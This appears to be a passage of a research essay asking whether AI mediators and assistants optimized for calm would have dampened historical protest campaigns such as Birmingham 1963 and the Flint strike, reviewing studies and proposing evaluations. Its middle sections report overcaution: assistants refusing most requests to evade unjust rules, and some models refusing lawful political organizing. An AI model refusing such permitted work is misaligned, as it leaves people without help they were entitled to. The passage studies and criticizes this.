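Just Stop Oil ended its disruptive protests in March 2025, saying it had won its demand for no new oil and gas licenses. Before winning the 2024 election, Labour had promised to issue no new licenses, so the group was not the only influence on the policy. Berglund and colleagues conclude that the protests made licensing more prominent and forced politicians to address it, without turning the public or policymakers against Britain's plan to reach net zero emissions. They found the effects on support for the climate movement and on state repression harder to judge.

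### How much can these studies tell us about abolition?

Asking people whether a protest changed their minds is a poor way to find out. In a poll reported by Climate Advocacy Lab, 69 percent of Republicans and 27 percent of Democrats said that disruptive, nonviolent protests reduced their support for climate action. Many of those Republicans probably had little support to lose, and they could use the question to express dislike of the protesters. Experiments avoid this problem by comparing people who read different stories, but participants who say they would attend a rally may not actually do so.

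Most of the studies also measure reactions within minutes or weeks, and first impressions may fade. According to a talk summarized by Commons Library, Social Change Lab found that disrupting the Grand National, a British horse race, worsened public attitudes toward animals at first, but attitudes had improved six months later. Positive effects can fade too, as they did in the German newspapers. Mayrhofer and colleagues point out that harmful effects appear mainly in laboratory experiments with fictional groups, while studies of real protests more often find neutral or positive effects.

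Researchers may also have a stake in the answer. A Yale review of 50 recent studies, reported by Grist in 2025, found that climate protests tended to help the cause and did not appear to backfire. One of the reviewers, Laura Thomas-Walters, is an activist with Extinction Rebellion. Her activism does not make the review wrong, but its conclusion is too reassuring given the French experiment.

Dickens disclosed that he had donated to PauseAI US, a group that organizes protests about AI. He set aside laboratory experiments and ordinary correlations and looked for natural experiments, most of which used rainfall, as Wasow did for the 1968 riots. The most convincing concerned the Tea Party, a conservative movement that held rallies across the United States in April 2009. Where it rained on the day of the rallies, the Republican vote share at a later election was about 1.5 points lower. The researchers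 repeated the test with rain on 627 other dates and almost never found an effect as large. A similar study of the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests failed this kind of check, because rain in six of nine irrelevant periods also appeared to change the vote.

Dickens was 90 percent confident that protests work in some contexts. To see how much unpublished failures might matter, he added one imaginary study that found no effect for each real study. His main estimate fell by almost half and was no longer statistically significant. The peaceful protests he reviewed were mostly lawful mass rallies, so they are weak evidence about sit-ins or blockades. The Tea Party result shows that protest can help conservative causes as well as progressive ones.

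Climate protest is also very different from abolition. Nearly everyone in Britain had heard of climate change before Just Stop Oil existed, so its protests could do little to raise awareness. Birmingham's sit-ins broke the segregation rules they opposed, and people could understand the grievance from a photograph, whereas a photograph of a blocked motorway mainly shows angry drivers. The rebels in Jamaica and the strikers in Flint imposed costs on people who profited from their work, so they did not depend on being liked, and surveys of bystanders would have missed most of what they achieved.

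### When disruption helps and when it backfires

Disruption seems to help most when someone has the power to end it by granting a specific demand. Shuman and colleagues argue that it must create pressure while leading opponents to believe that the protesters will stop once they get what they asked for. Otherwise opponents may prefer repression. The Flint strikers met this condition, since GM could restart its factories by settling. When the radicals seem unwilling to compromise, a moderate group can offer a settlement instead, as Carrie Chapman Catt did while Alice Paul's picketers were in jail.

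For disruption to work, the opposition also has to be weak enough to give way. Shuman and colleagues describe a study of the Southern sit-ins in which protests could still change policy in counties where 58 percent had voted for segregationist policies, but had the least effect where segregationist voting was extremely high. Similarly, a mixture of peaceful and violent Black Lives Matter protests in 2020 increased conservatives' support for the movement's policies only in fairly liberal counties. In Apollo Surveys' *Social Change and Protests* (2023), 69 percent of 120 academics who study movements thought disruptive tactics were effective for issues that already had high public awareness and support. A campaign that faces a hostile local majority can still win if outsiders can overrule that majority, as Congress overruled Alabama.

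Disruption helps if it falls on the people who can grant the demand. Thomas-Walters recommends disrupting banks and corporations for this reason. Social Change Lab found no drop in support for climate policies after Just Stop Oil blockaded oil depots in April 2022, and suspects that the motorway protest was riskier because it inconvenienced the public. Joly and colleagues make a similar point about road blockades in general, in which drivers look like hostages in somebody else's dispute.

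Protest is most likely to backfire when protesters hurt people, as the suffragettes did with their letter bombs. It is also likely to backfire when the disruption falls on bystanders, when most of the audience already rejects the cause, or when hostile newspapers can cover the tactic and ignore the cause. Which tactics people consider too extreme varies by country. Hendrik Meyer, who studies German coverage of climate protest, suggested to the University of Hamburg that blocking cars may offend Germans the way violence offends people elsewhere.

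Disruption is also a poor way to recruit. Shuman and colleagues suggest that a movement may need peaceful protest to grow and later disruption to use its size to change policy, although few studies have followed a movement long enough to test this. The order matters because repression removes activists from a movement. In July 2024 a British court sentenced five Just Stop Oil members to between four and five years in prison. A group that loses people at that rate has to replace them while using the tactics least likely to attract new members.

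## How do today's AI mediators and assistants handle conflict and rule-breaking?

Developers can build something like a calm-optimizing system without aiming for calm directly. An AI mediator built to produce agreement, or an assistant that avoids helping anyone break a rule, could give much the same advice as the Birmingham clergymen. Researchers have recently tested both kinds of system, mostly on problems far smaller than segregation.

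### A dispute over a basketball jersey

Hale and Gratch tested AI mediators on a dispute between an online buyer and a seller. The buyer had ordered a jersey for a sick nephew, believed the wrong one had arrived, and wanted a refund. The seller thought the buyer had misread the listing, and each had posted a bad review of the other. In each of the 164 disputes, a person played the seller and an AI model played the buyer. Some pairs negotiated with an AI mediator, some with an untrained human mediator recruited online, and some with no mediator.

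The AI mediator consisted of two language models. After each message, a smaller model rated from 1 to 10 how much the dispute needed an intervention, and if the score was above 7, a larger model wrote one. Human and AI mediators received nearly the same instructions. They were to step in if the talks became hostile or stuck, if the two sides misunderstood each other, if one side made unreasonable demands, or if somebody asked for help, and to look for agreements that benefited both sides. The AI mediator was therefore designed to do more than keep people calm, although hostile language could trigger it.

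The AI mediator did calm people down. Another model scored the share of negative emotion in the sellers' messages, and the average fell from 0.24 just before the AI mediator's messages to 0.18 just after them. It did not fall significantly with human mediators or without a mediator. The scores are rough, because the model's ratings matched human ratings moderately well for anger but hardly at all for fear and sadness.

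Calmer sellers did not clearly settle more often. One side walked away from 47 percent of the disputes with an AI mediator, 54 percent of those without a mediator and 58 percent of those with a human one, but chance could easily explain these differences. The AI mediators seemed better at finding trades when the two sides cared about different things, though that result narrowly missed the usual standard for significance (p = 0.056). It is plausible because they suggested a trade at 38 percent of their opportunities, compared with 7 percent for the human mediators. The human mediators were novices, and professionals might have done better.

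A buyer and a seller can easily trade over a refund and a bad review, but it is harder to see what Black residents of Birmingham should have traded for a seat at a lunch counter. The instruction about unreasonable demands would also cause trouble in a political dispute, because the mediator would have to decide which demands are unreasonable, and many white Alabamians would have said desegregation was. Sellers and human mediators in the experiment also earned a bonus only if the talks ended in agreement, whereas Shuttlesworth got better terms in Birmingham by refusing a truce.

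*A Framework for AI-Supported Mediation in Community-based Online Collaboration* says that existing AI mediators work mainly from the participants' stated positions and the discussion itself. It argues that good mediation also requires knowing a group's norms, roles and relationships. A mediator with only a transcript of the May 1963 talks might not have known that the merchants had broken their promise from the previous September.

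### How the Habermas Machine works

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine handles political questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Its name refers to Jürgen Habermas, a political theorist who emphasized the role of communication in reaching mutual understanding. The machine writes a statement that people with different views can endorse. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe the steps:

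1. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion and gives reasons for it.
2. A language model uses these opinions to draft many possible group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model predicts, from each person's opinion, how much that person would agree with each draft. The system turns the predictions into a ranking for each person.
4. A voting rule called the Schulze method combines the rankings. It compares the drafts two at a time, so a draft that most members would prefer to every rival wins.
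5. The members see the leading drafts, rank them for themselves, and write critiques of the winner.
6. The machine drafts new statements that respond to the critiques and holds another simulated election. The members rank the results, then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) reports that more than 5,700 people took part in evaluations of an AI mediator, and about 56 percent preferred its statements to those of human mediators. The AI produced its statements in seconds, while people took several minutes. The groups were also less divided on the questions afterwards.

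The first statements reflected majority and minority opinions in proportion to how many people held them, and the statements revised after the critiques gave minority opinions more than proportional weight. This is good evidence that an AI mediator doesn't have to favor the majority at the expense of dissenters. But the groups had at most five members, and holding a minority opinion is different from having a weak bargaining position. A merchant and a customer he refuses to serve would count equally in the machine's election, even though the merchant controls the lunch counter.

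Tessler and colleagues, some of whom built the machine, think it could help much larger groups deliberate, but they point out several problems. In a large and diverse group, optimizing for endorsement might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance". One option is to divide 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, find common ground at each table, and then combine the tables' statements in stages that residents can inspect. The second model may also misread people who write in nonstandard English or struggle to explain their views, which would distort their votes in the simulated election. The participants also never talk to one another, which frees them from social pressure but may leave them without the trust they need to carry out an agreement.

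The problem of bland statements matters most here. The Habermas Machine searches for widely endorsed statements and does not measure hostility, but its results can resemble those of a system that optimizes for calm. A statement that Birmingham's Black and white residents all wanted progress without violence might have won broad approval without desegregating any lunch counters.

### Does optimizing for agreement depoliticize conflict?

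Some critics object to agreement as a goal. According to Zaghouani, Volpe argued in 2025 that optimizing for consensus may conflict with communicative autonomy, roughly people's freedom to form and defend their own positions through discussion. Volpe adds that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. On this view, a group can deliberate well and still end up divided, with each side understanding the other better. The Habermas Machine selects statements by how many people will probably endorse them, which doesn't measure that kind of success.

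In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández examines the idea of democracy built into the machine's design. As Zaghouani summarizes the argument, designers commit themselves to a view of what deliberation is for when they choose what to optimize, what data to train on and how to combine people's preferences. Tessler and colleagues accept part of this, noting that researchers tested several ways of weighing preferences in an earlier version, from counting everyone equally to considering only the most dissatisfied participant. Someone still has to choose among these methods, and in a real conflict that choice would be political.

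In *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025) criticize presenting technology as a fix for the problems of citizens' assemblies, in which a small group of residents discusses public policy. They argue that this reinforces "depoliticisation and disintermediation", which means treating a political conflict as a technical problem and bypassing the organizations, such as parties and unions, that stand between individuals and the government. They also argue that democracy should be oriented toward mass politics and collective actors.

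The Habermas Machine collects opinions from individuals, so a union could take part only as a set of separate workers. The history of strikes suggests that this limitation matters. General Motors negotiated in 1937 because the union could keep the company's plants idle, and a summary of what workers and managers agreed on would not have had that effect.

The objection that the machine depoliticizes conflict is weaker when people can be heard without applying pressure. A group's statement about the voting age could inform legislators without displacing anyone's campaign, and the machine doesn't stop people from marching or striking. It would depoliticize a conflict mainly if officials used its statements instead of bargaining with the protesters.

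### Requests to get around unjust rules

Assistants can affect a campaign earlier than mediators can, while its members are still deciding what to do. Pattison and colleagues tested assistants with 1,290 invented cases where a user asked for help evading a rule. For comparison, some of the rules were just. The others had unjust or absurd content, came from an illegitimate authority, applied unfairly, or allowed a justified exception. The rule-makers ranged from national governments to landlords. The researchers used a language model to screen out cases where a politically moderate person would not immediately recognize the problem.

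The study tested 18 configurations of models from seven families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, on the cases. Another model classified each answer by whether it enabled the user to do what they had asked about. "Refusals" therefore include long, sympathetic answers that suggested a lawyer or a formal complaint but gave the user no way around the rule.

The models refused 75.4 percent of the requests to evade indefensible rules. More than half of those requests called for knowledge that could be dangerous elsewhere, such as how to defeat a lock or an alarm, but the models still refused 59.6 percent of the requests in which the screening found no such danger. They helped with 24.6 percent of all requests to evade indefensible rules and only 4.2 percent of requests to evade just ones, so whether a rule was just did affect their responses. They often discussed whether a rule deserved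 obedience and then refused anyway.

The models differed widely:

| Model | Helped evade indefensible rules | Helped evade just rules |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 58.0% | 33.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.8% | 3.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.1% | 2.9% |
| GPT-5.4, with extended reasoning | 9.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 7.7% | 0.5% |

Grok 4 helped most often, but it also helped with a third of the requests to evade just rules, so it was more permissive than discerning. Claude and GPT-5.4 both almost always refused to help evade just rules, but Claude helped more than three times as often as GPT-5.4 when the rule was indefensible. A developer can apparently reduce unjustified refusals substantially without helping many people evade just rules.

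Evading a rule privately is different from protesting against it. In the study, each user had to ask for help breaking a rule rather than challenging it. In one case, a volunteer who left water for refugees in the desert wanted to disable a truck's GPS tracker so nobody could see where it stopped. GPT-5.4 mini refused, but offered to draft a message to civil liberties organizations. The closest parallel in the four campaigns is hiding people who had escaped from slavery. A sit-in, by contrast, depends on people seeing it, and King asked protesters to break the law openly and accept the penalty. A model that refuses all requests about GPS trackers could therefore still help organize a march.

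The study included some civil disobedience, defined as publicly breaking a rule to expose an injustice and prompt reform. In its example, a group of tenants openly refuses to pay a rent increase. A related category covers collective refusals, such as a walkout by warehouse workers whose new schedule eliminates their breaks. The published results combine these cases with other justified exceptions, including jaywalking across an empty street. Models helped with 22.7 percent of the requests in this group, the lowest rate for any type of indefensible rule or justified exception. Because the group is so mixed, readers can infer little from that rate about how models treat protesters.

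### Requests to organize lawful protest

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested requests closer to the ordinary work of a campaign. They gave ten models, including some newer ones such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, 216 lawful, nonviolent political requests. The user wanted either to organize other people or only to express an opinion, and either supported or opposed the government. The requests were set in China, a foreign democracy or a fictional country, and the researchers changed only the city names and the word for the government between countries.

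The table shows the percentage of requests in English that each group of models explicitly refused. The last two columns are averages over all locations. The open-weight group consists of two small models that anyone can download, one American and one Chinese.

| Models | Set in China | Set in a democracy | Set in a fictional country | Organizing others | Expressing an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
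| Four from Chinese developers | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% | 59.7% | 32.6% |
| Four from U.S. developers | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 15.0% | 0.5% |
| Two open-weight models | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% | 48.6% | 5.6% |

When researchers asked the Chinese model Kimi to help organize a lawful petition in a Canadian city, it provided a detailed plan. When they changed the city to a Chinese one, it refused and pointed the user to official channels.

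The four American models refused none of the requests set in democracies, which is reassuring for campaigners there. In this respect, the models did not behave like the clergymen. They refused almost a quarter of the requests about China, and we can't tell why from the study. They may have refused because users could be arrested, or because they treat Chinese politics as a sensitive topic. Either way, people who want to organize in China get less help, even though organizing is more dangerous there.

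The Chinese models refused 53.7 percent of requests to mobilize people in support of a government, but only 41.7 percent of requests to criticize one. This resembles a pattern earlier researchers found in Chinese censorship, which often tolerates criticism but suppresses posts that could bring people together. When the activity was not political, organizing raised refusals by only about 8 percentage points, so general caution about organizing does not explain the difference.

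Chinese regulations from 2023 require AI providers to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. Those rules may explain the refusals, but Liu and colleagues could not separate the rules' effect from the effects of training data or other choices by developers. When they compared models across a wider range of harmful requests, they also found no clear evidence that Chinese models' extra refusals are specific to politics. The comparisons between requests that differed only in location are stronger evidence.

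A model that withholds help with organizing can weaken a campaign even if everyone involved is polite. A filter that scored only tone would allow a respectful petition, while these models might refuse to help anyone collect signatures for it. They can also withhold help without explicitly refusing, which a count of refusals would miss. When the researchers repeated the experiment in Chinese, the Chinese models deflected 23 percent of the political requests, compared with 2 percent in English, often by sending users to official channels or hedging their help heavily.

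Neither study closely matches King's march on April 12, 1963. Pattison and colleagues mostly tested private evasion, while the march was public and nonviolent. Liu and colleagues included only lawful activity, and the march defied a court order. Even if an assistant helped with a rally and refused to help disable a tracker, we could not infer from those responses what it would do for someone planning that march.

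### What developers tell their models

OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, in 2024. That version told models not to promote, facilitate or engage in illegal activity. Taken literally, this rule would forbid helping to plan a sit-in wherever sit-ins are illegal, however unjust the law. OpenAI has revised the document several times since.

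Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, takes a less rule-based approach. It says Claude should weigh many values against one another, including the rule of law and political freedom. It also says Claude should refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, and compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. That refusal would help protesters if the authorities wanted to use Claude against them. The constitution gives Claude less guidance about protesters who want its help to break an unjust law.

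### Models that rarely disagree

Training can also make models agreeable when no written rule requires it. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (Bian, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared chats between people with group chats simulated by eight models, in which each participant played a different social role. The models used fewer words of disagreement and negation than people did and had a more positive tone. In another test with one small model, the tone grew more positive as the group expanded beyond five participants.

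Bian and colleagues found a possible cause in two collections of rated answers of the kind developers use to train models. Higher-rated answers were more positive in tone than lower-rated ones, so a model that learns from such ratings may learn to avoid conflict. This is only a correlation, and they did not test it by training models with and without the ratings. Two models designed for step-by-step reasoning were less consistently positive than the others.

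These results come from older models, such as GPT-4o, in casual conversations with nothing at stake. Models that play strikers or segregationists might argue more. The human chats also came from paid strangers, who had little reason to quarrel, so the comparison doesn't measure how well models imitate people in a bitter dispute.

This tendency to agree could matter if a mediator used simulated residents to predict how a community would respond to a settlement. Models playing Birmingham's Black residents might have accepted the truce that Burke Marshall first proposed in May 1963. The mediator would have had no warning that Shuttlesworth would reject it, or why.

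## Which campaigns would a calm-optimizing AI have dampened?

Researchers have tested AI mediators and assistants mostly on small disputes and private rule-breaking, so working out what such systems would have done in Birmingham or Flint takes some imagination. The answer depends on what the imagined system counts. Here are three versions:

- The hostility minimizer picks whichever intervention should produce the least open hostility over the next month. It counts insults, threats, confrontations and injuries, and has no information about the grievance.
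- The consensus mediator looks for the statement that most of the recognized parties will accept, much as the Habermas Machine does. It does not measure hostility.
- The full-cost system counts hostility as well, but adds the harm of the existing injustice for every month it continues, and looks ten years ahead.

Only the hostility minimizer strictly optimizes for calm. The consensus mediator often has the same effect, because people in a dispute can usually agree to stop fighting before they agree on anything else. The full-cost system is included for comparison.

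This section assumes that each system could work as a moderator, a mediator or an assistant, that anyone in the dispute could use it, and that it had only the information available at the time. In April 1963, for example, nobody knew that the Birmingham campaign would win.

### Eight episodes

The table gives the most likely intervention in each episode: soften the words, delay the action, settle early, or decline to help. "None" means the system would let the campaign go ahead. The word in brackets shows how confident we can be that a system with this design would act this way, not how much its action would have changed history. The entries are judgments, since nobody has run these systems on these events.

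| Episode | Hostility minimizer | Consensus mediator | Full-cost system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Douglass's speech, 1852 | Soften (high): he ridicules his own audience | Soften (medium): the churches he attacks would have to agree | None (high): slavery does far more harm than a speech |
| Antislavery mailings, 1835 | Decline (high): Southern anger is easy to foresee | Settle (medium): most whites, North and South, would accept keeping the tracts out of the South | None (low): the tracts may bring a crackdown without converting anyone |
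| Suffrage truce, 1910 | Delay (high): the truce keeps the streets quiet | Settle (high): the Conciliation Bill is already a compromise | Settle (medium): some votes soon are worth having, if the government finds time for the bill |
| Arson and bombs, 1912–14 | Decline (high): fires endanger people | Settle (medium): a pause in return for a new bill | Decline (high): bystanders could die, and success is unlikely |
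| White House pickets, 1917 | Soften (medium): the pickets are silent, but their banners anger crowds | Delay (medium): most organized suffragists prefer lobbying in wartime | None (medium): the pickets injure nobody |
| Flint, January 1937 | Settle (high): the strikers leave and talks begin | Settle (medium): most idle workers want to go back | Settle (low): only if the machines stay idle |
| Birmingham, spring 1963 | Delay (high): a new city government is a reason to wait | Settle (medium): King and the business leaders would both take an early truce | None for the boycott and sit-ins (medium); delay for the children's marches (low) |
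| Selma, March 9, 1965 | Delay (high): troopers attacked the last march | Settle (high): King and the police would both go along with a retreat | Delay (medium): a court hearing is days away |

The hostility minimizer intervenes against the campaigners in all eight rows, partly because each row describes a tense moment. It would not intervene on a quiet day. But it gives the silent pickets much the same advice as the arsonists, even though only the arsonists clearly needed it.

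A calm-optimizing AI would probably have done the most damage in Flint and Birmingham. In both places the campaigners had leverage only while the confrontation lasted, and the AI would have asked them to end it first. The union in Flint nearly gave up the plants in mid-January in exchange for talks, and the Birmingham campaign was close to defeat in late April, so a little more pressure might have made either campaign fail. The Selma campaign was less vulnerable in March 1965, because the Justice Department was already drafting a voting rights law and the marchers could wait a week without losing much. The campaign would have lost more if the AI had prevented the March 7 attack by calling off that day's march.

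The suffrage campaign probably had the least to lose from a calm-optimizing AI after 1910. Its militants tried a long truce on their own, and persuading them not to burn buildings would have spared bystanders without much harm to the cause. The AI would have done more harm by talking Christabel Pankhurst out of interrupting meetings in 1905.

A calm-optimizing AI would have affected mainly the language and mailings of American abolitionists. British abolitionists relied more on respectful petitions and a sugar boycott, which the AI would have had less reason to interfere with. If anyone in Jamaica had consulted it, it would have tried to stop Samuel Sharpe's strike.

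### What softening removes

Douglass promised to use "the severest language I can command", and called his listeners' prayers hypocrisy and their celebration a sham. He also told them that under the Fugitive Slave Law of 1850 a judge received ten dollars for sending a person into slavery and five for letting that person go. A careful editor could soften the speech by cutting the insults and still keep the passage about the fees, which is arguably more damaging.

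AI tools don't seem to be that careful. ScienceBlog's *AI Writing Tools Quietly Neutralize Human Emotions* reports a study in which social media posts rephrased with AI lost much of their emotional intensity, whichever model people used and whatever instructions they gave it. AI can also weaken the argument itself, which in an abolitionist speech would be the case against slavery. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) found that heavy use of language models led to nearly 70 percent more essays that stayed neutral on the question they were meant to answer.

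Deleting toxic posts can also change what people talk about. Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz estimated the effect of removing such posts from a representative sample of 5 million American political tweets. Removing them shifted the mix of content about as much as deleting 4 of 67 topics at random would. Slavery infuriated people on both sides, so discussion of it would have been an obvious candidate to shrink.

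Filters also make plain mistakes, even with the Declaration of Independence, the document Douglass built his speech around. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 283*, Facebook's automated moderation once flagged parts of it as hate speech after a small Texas newspaper posted them. Facebook admitted the error.

The "decline" entries are better supported, because today's assistants already refuse most requests to get around unjust rules. Pattison and colleagues found that in more than half of those refusals, the assistant discussed whether the rule deserved obedience. An assistant could have explained to King why the court order against his march was unjust and still declined to help him plan the march.

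### A numerical example

We can use some invented numbers to help separate the effect of the system's short time horizon from the effect of the harm it leaves out.

Suppose a town has an unjust law. While everyone stays calm, there are 2 units of hostility a month. A disruptive campaign raises hostility to 8 units a month for three months. If the campaign succeeds, hostility then drops to 1 unit a month because the grievance is gone. If it fails, hostility returns to 2.

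Over T months, staying calm costs 2T units. If the campaign succeeds with probability p, it costs on average

24 + (T − 3)(2 − p)

The 24 is three months at 8 units, and 2 − p is the average monthly level after that. The campaign produces less hostility overall only when

T > 3 + 18/p

The campaign adds 6 units a month for three months, or 18 in all. It then saves an average of p units a month, so it takes another 18/p months to offset the 18 added units.

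Now count the injustice too, at 5 units a month until reform. Calm costs 7 units a month. The campaign costs 13 a month for three months, then 1 a month if it succeeds or 7 if it fails. Campaigning still adds 18 units, because the injustice continues during those three months either way. But success now saves 6 units a month instead of 1, so the condition becomes

T > 3 + 3/p

| Chance of success | Hostility only | Hostility and injustice |
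|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 21 months | 6 months |
| p = 0.25 | 75 months | 15 months |

A system that counted only hostility over less than 21 months would advise against even a campaign that was certain to win. If a system with a one-year horizon also counted the injustice, it would accept any campaign with a better than one-in-three chance of winning.

Even a system that counts only hostility and ignores the injustice would accept campaigns with at least about a 15 percent chance of success if it counted hostility over ten years. Using a short horizon and ignoring the injustice are therefore separate faults, and fixing either one makes the system much less likely to dampen protest.

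Using a longer horizon and counting the injustice can together make the AI reckless. With a ten-year horizon, the example then favors any campaign with more than about a 3 percent chance of success, because it assumes that a failed campaign does no extra harm after the third month. That assumption is often false. If a failed campaign left hostility at 4 units a month instead of 2, a campaign with a 25 percent chance of success would never reduce expected total harm, however long the horizon, even with the injustice counted. This is why the full-cost system in the table still declines to help with arson.

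The example also assumes that the law would last forever without a campaign. Suppose elections or lawsuits would eventually end it. Counting the injustice as a harm, disruption is worthwhile only if the wait would be longer than 3 + 3/p months, which is 15 months when p is 0.25. The clergymen expected the new city government to act fairly soon and King did not, so they could have disagreed about the length of the wait even if they agreed on every other number.

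Somebody also has to choose the figure of 5 units a month for the harm of the injustice. Lowering it to 1 raises the threshold for a campaign with a 25 percent chance from 15 months to 39. Henry Pinckney's committee, which wrote the gag rule to restore tranquility, in effect put the harm of slavery at zero. A full-cost system using that number would have counted only hostility.

### Would it have restrained the mobs and the police?

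The discussion so far assumes that the AI advised only campaigners. If everyone had used it, it would also have urged the crowd in Charleston to leave the mail sacks alone, GM's guards to let the food through, and Connor to put away the hoses. If it had stopped the mob that killed Elijah Lovejoy, or the bombers in Birmingham, it would have saved lives. Black Southerners and abolitionists suffered far more violence than they committed, so restraint on all sides would have protected them more than their opponents.

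An assistant reaches only the people who consult it. King's volunteers, trained in nonviolence, would have been much more open to advice about restraint than the men who broke into the Charleston post office. Slavery also depended on daily violence on private land. A system that recorded every whipping would have rated plantations among the most hostile places in the country, but slaveholders would probably not have allowed it to record them.

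Restraint applied equally to all sides still favors those who benefit from the existing arrangement, because it leaves that arrangement in place. An AI built to minimize hostility would have rated Albany, Georgia, a success because the police stayed calm, even though segregation survived.

### Campaigners had heard it all before

Human moderates urged campaigners to de-escalate for more than a century, and the best-known campaigners rejected the advice. Douglass mocked it, King answered it from jail, and Shuttlesworth refused a truce that King had accepted. They might also have rejected the same advice from an AI.

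The leaders probably would have persisted despite a calming AI, but their followers might not have. In April 1963 most Black residents of Birmingham stayed away from the demonstrations. Many of them must have asked a relative or a pastor whether to go. If they had asked an assistant designed to keep things calm, it would have answered each of them privately, and King could not have published a reply. Liu and colleagues make the related point that only the person who asked sees a refusal, whereas anyone can find and count deleted posts.

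An assistant can also withhold help, which the clergymen could not do. That would have mattered little in 1963, when organizers had churches, telephones and duplicating machines. It matters more to a campaign that relies on an assistant to draft and translate its leaflets and schedule its volunteers. Pattison and colleagues describe a slower effect. People have traditionally shared advice about getting around bad rules in public forums, where others can find it later. If they ask a model privately instead, and it refuses, the forums gain no new advice.

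### One adviser for everybody

The eight clergymen were among many people giving advice, but a single AI system could give the same answer to everyone who asked. This matters even if its advice is no more cautious than the average person's.

Suppose that students in 100 towns each ask an adviser whether to hold a sit-in, and that each adviser has a 10 percent chance of saying yes. If the advisers are independent, the chance that at least one group hears yes is more than 99.99 percent. If all 100 groups consult one system that gives everyone the same answer, the chance is only 10 percent. One yes can matter a great deal, because sit-ins spread quickly to other Southern cities after four students held one in Greensboro in 1960. A single system that favored sit-ins would also carry a risk, since it could lead all 100 groups into the same mistake.

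More than a billion people use language models, according to Abdulhai and colleagues, most often for help with writing. But they don't all use the same model, and the ones Pattison and colleagues tested differed greatly in how often they helped, so a campaigner who gets a refusal from one can try another. Switching helps less if the models share habits. Liu and colleagues point out that a restriction in a company's online service applies only to that service, while a restriction trained into a model stays in every copy, including copies used in other countries.

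### Campaigns that needed calming

The hostility minimizer would have given some campaigns good advice. It might have strengthened the Women's Social and Political Union's campaign by persuading the group to give up arson and window-breaking but keep its processions, prayers and hunger strikes. It could also have helped many strikers by talking them out of violence, if Taft and Ross were right that violence in strikes almost always hurt the union.

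An AI adviser would have had less to offer where nobody planned the violence. The people who rioted after King's murder held no strategy meeting where it could have urged restraint. An AI moderator could have slowed the spread of rumors and threats that week, but it might also have delayed the news that brought people out to peaceful memorial marches.

### Modern models know who won

Asking real models what they would recommend in the eight episodes would be an unreliable check on these judgments, because the models have been trained on King's letter and on accounts of how the campaigns ended. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) describes this problem in financial research: training data contain both the original news and later accounts of what followed, so a model learns events and outcomes together. A model that approves of the Birmingham marches may only be repeating later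 opinion of them. If so, the test would overstate its tolerance for disruption by an unknown campaign today.

Telling the model to forget later events does not solve this. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth write in *History LLMs* that no prompt can fully remove hindsight from a model trained on modern text. They compare such a model to a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement, who cannot forget the war that followed. *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* (2025) cites an experiment on company earnings calls in which instructions to use only information from before a given date reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

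Hindsight also affects a model's values. The essay *token and taboo* notes that developers train models to be harmless by current norms, and that in 1850 it would have been taboo in America to say there was nothing wrong with interracial relationships. Today's model would recognize segregation as wrong even if it didn't recognize the Birmingham campaign. An assistant built in 1963 would have learned the norms of that time, when most Americans disliked the demonstrations.

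### Testing with disguised documents

Researchers could reduce the first kind of hindsight by disguising the events:

1. Collect documents from before each decision, such as the clergymen's statement, the court order and reports of the merchants' broken promise.
2. Change the names, places and dates, and cut anything that gives away the outcome.
3. Ask several other models to identify the event. If they can, revise the documents or drop the case.
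4. Have the system under test advise an organizer, a police chief and a mediator, and record whether it softens, delays, settles or declines.
5. Repeat the test with the real names restored. Any change in the advice is a rough measure of contamination.

Wang, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *SocietyBench*, have already built tools for disguising events, which they used to test how well models forecast social events. They took five recent events, including a conflict between the United States and Iran and a legal fight over TikTok, replaced every name in the record, and shifted all the dates in each event by the same amount, up to 180 days. Three models then tried to identify each event, for up to five rounds of revision, and the researchers rejected events that remained easy to identify. When they restored the real names and dates, scores for predicting whether something would happen rose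 by only 1 point out of 100 on average.

Birmingham would be harder to disguise than a recent news story. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that identifies Barack Obama without naming him, by referring to the 44th president of the world's most powerful country. A minister who writes from jail to eight clergymen is nearly as easy to identify.

Heavier disguise can also remove information that a model legitimately needs. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) examines this problem using company calls that took place after the models' training data ended. The details that most clearly identify a protest are often the grievance itself. If researchers removed every reference to race from the Birmingham documents, even the full-cost system would have no injustice to count. It would be better to move the events to an invented country, with an invented minority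 that cannot eat at lunch counters or register to vote.

Little-known campaigns would avoid much of the problem of memorization. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models had memorized obscure old books by asking each to fill in 60 missing names that could not be guessed from context. The models got none right in 240 attempts. A forgotten strike or failed petition drive may therefore be a fairer test than the Flint sit-down strike. Some cases should also involve unjust causes. If a system gave the same advice to Black people boycotting segregated stores and white people boycotting integrated schools, researchers would know that it was ignoring the cause.

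The hostility scores would need checking as well, because software trained on modern web pages to detect toxic language does poorly on historical text. It might miss a deadly insult from 1852 or flag an ordinary sermon.

### Testing with models from the past

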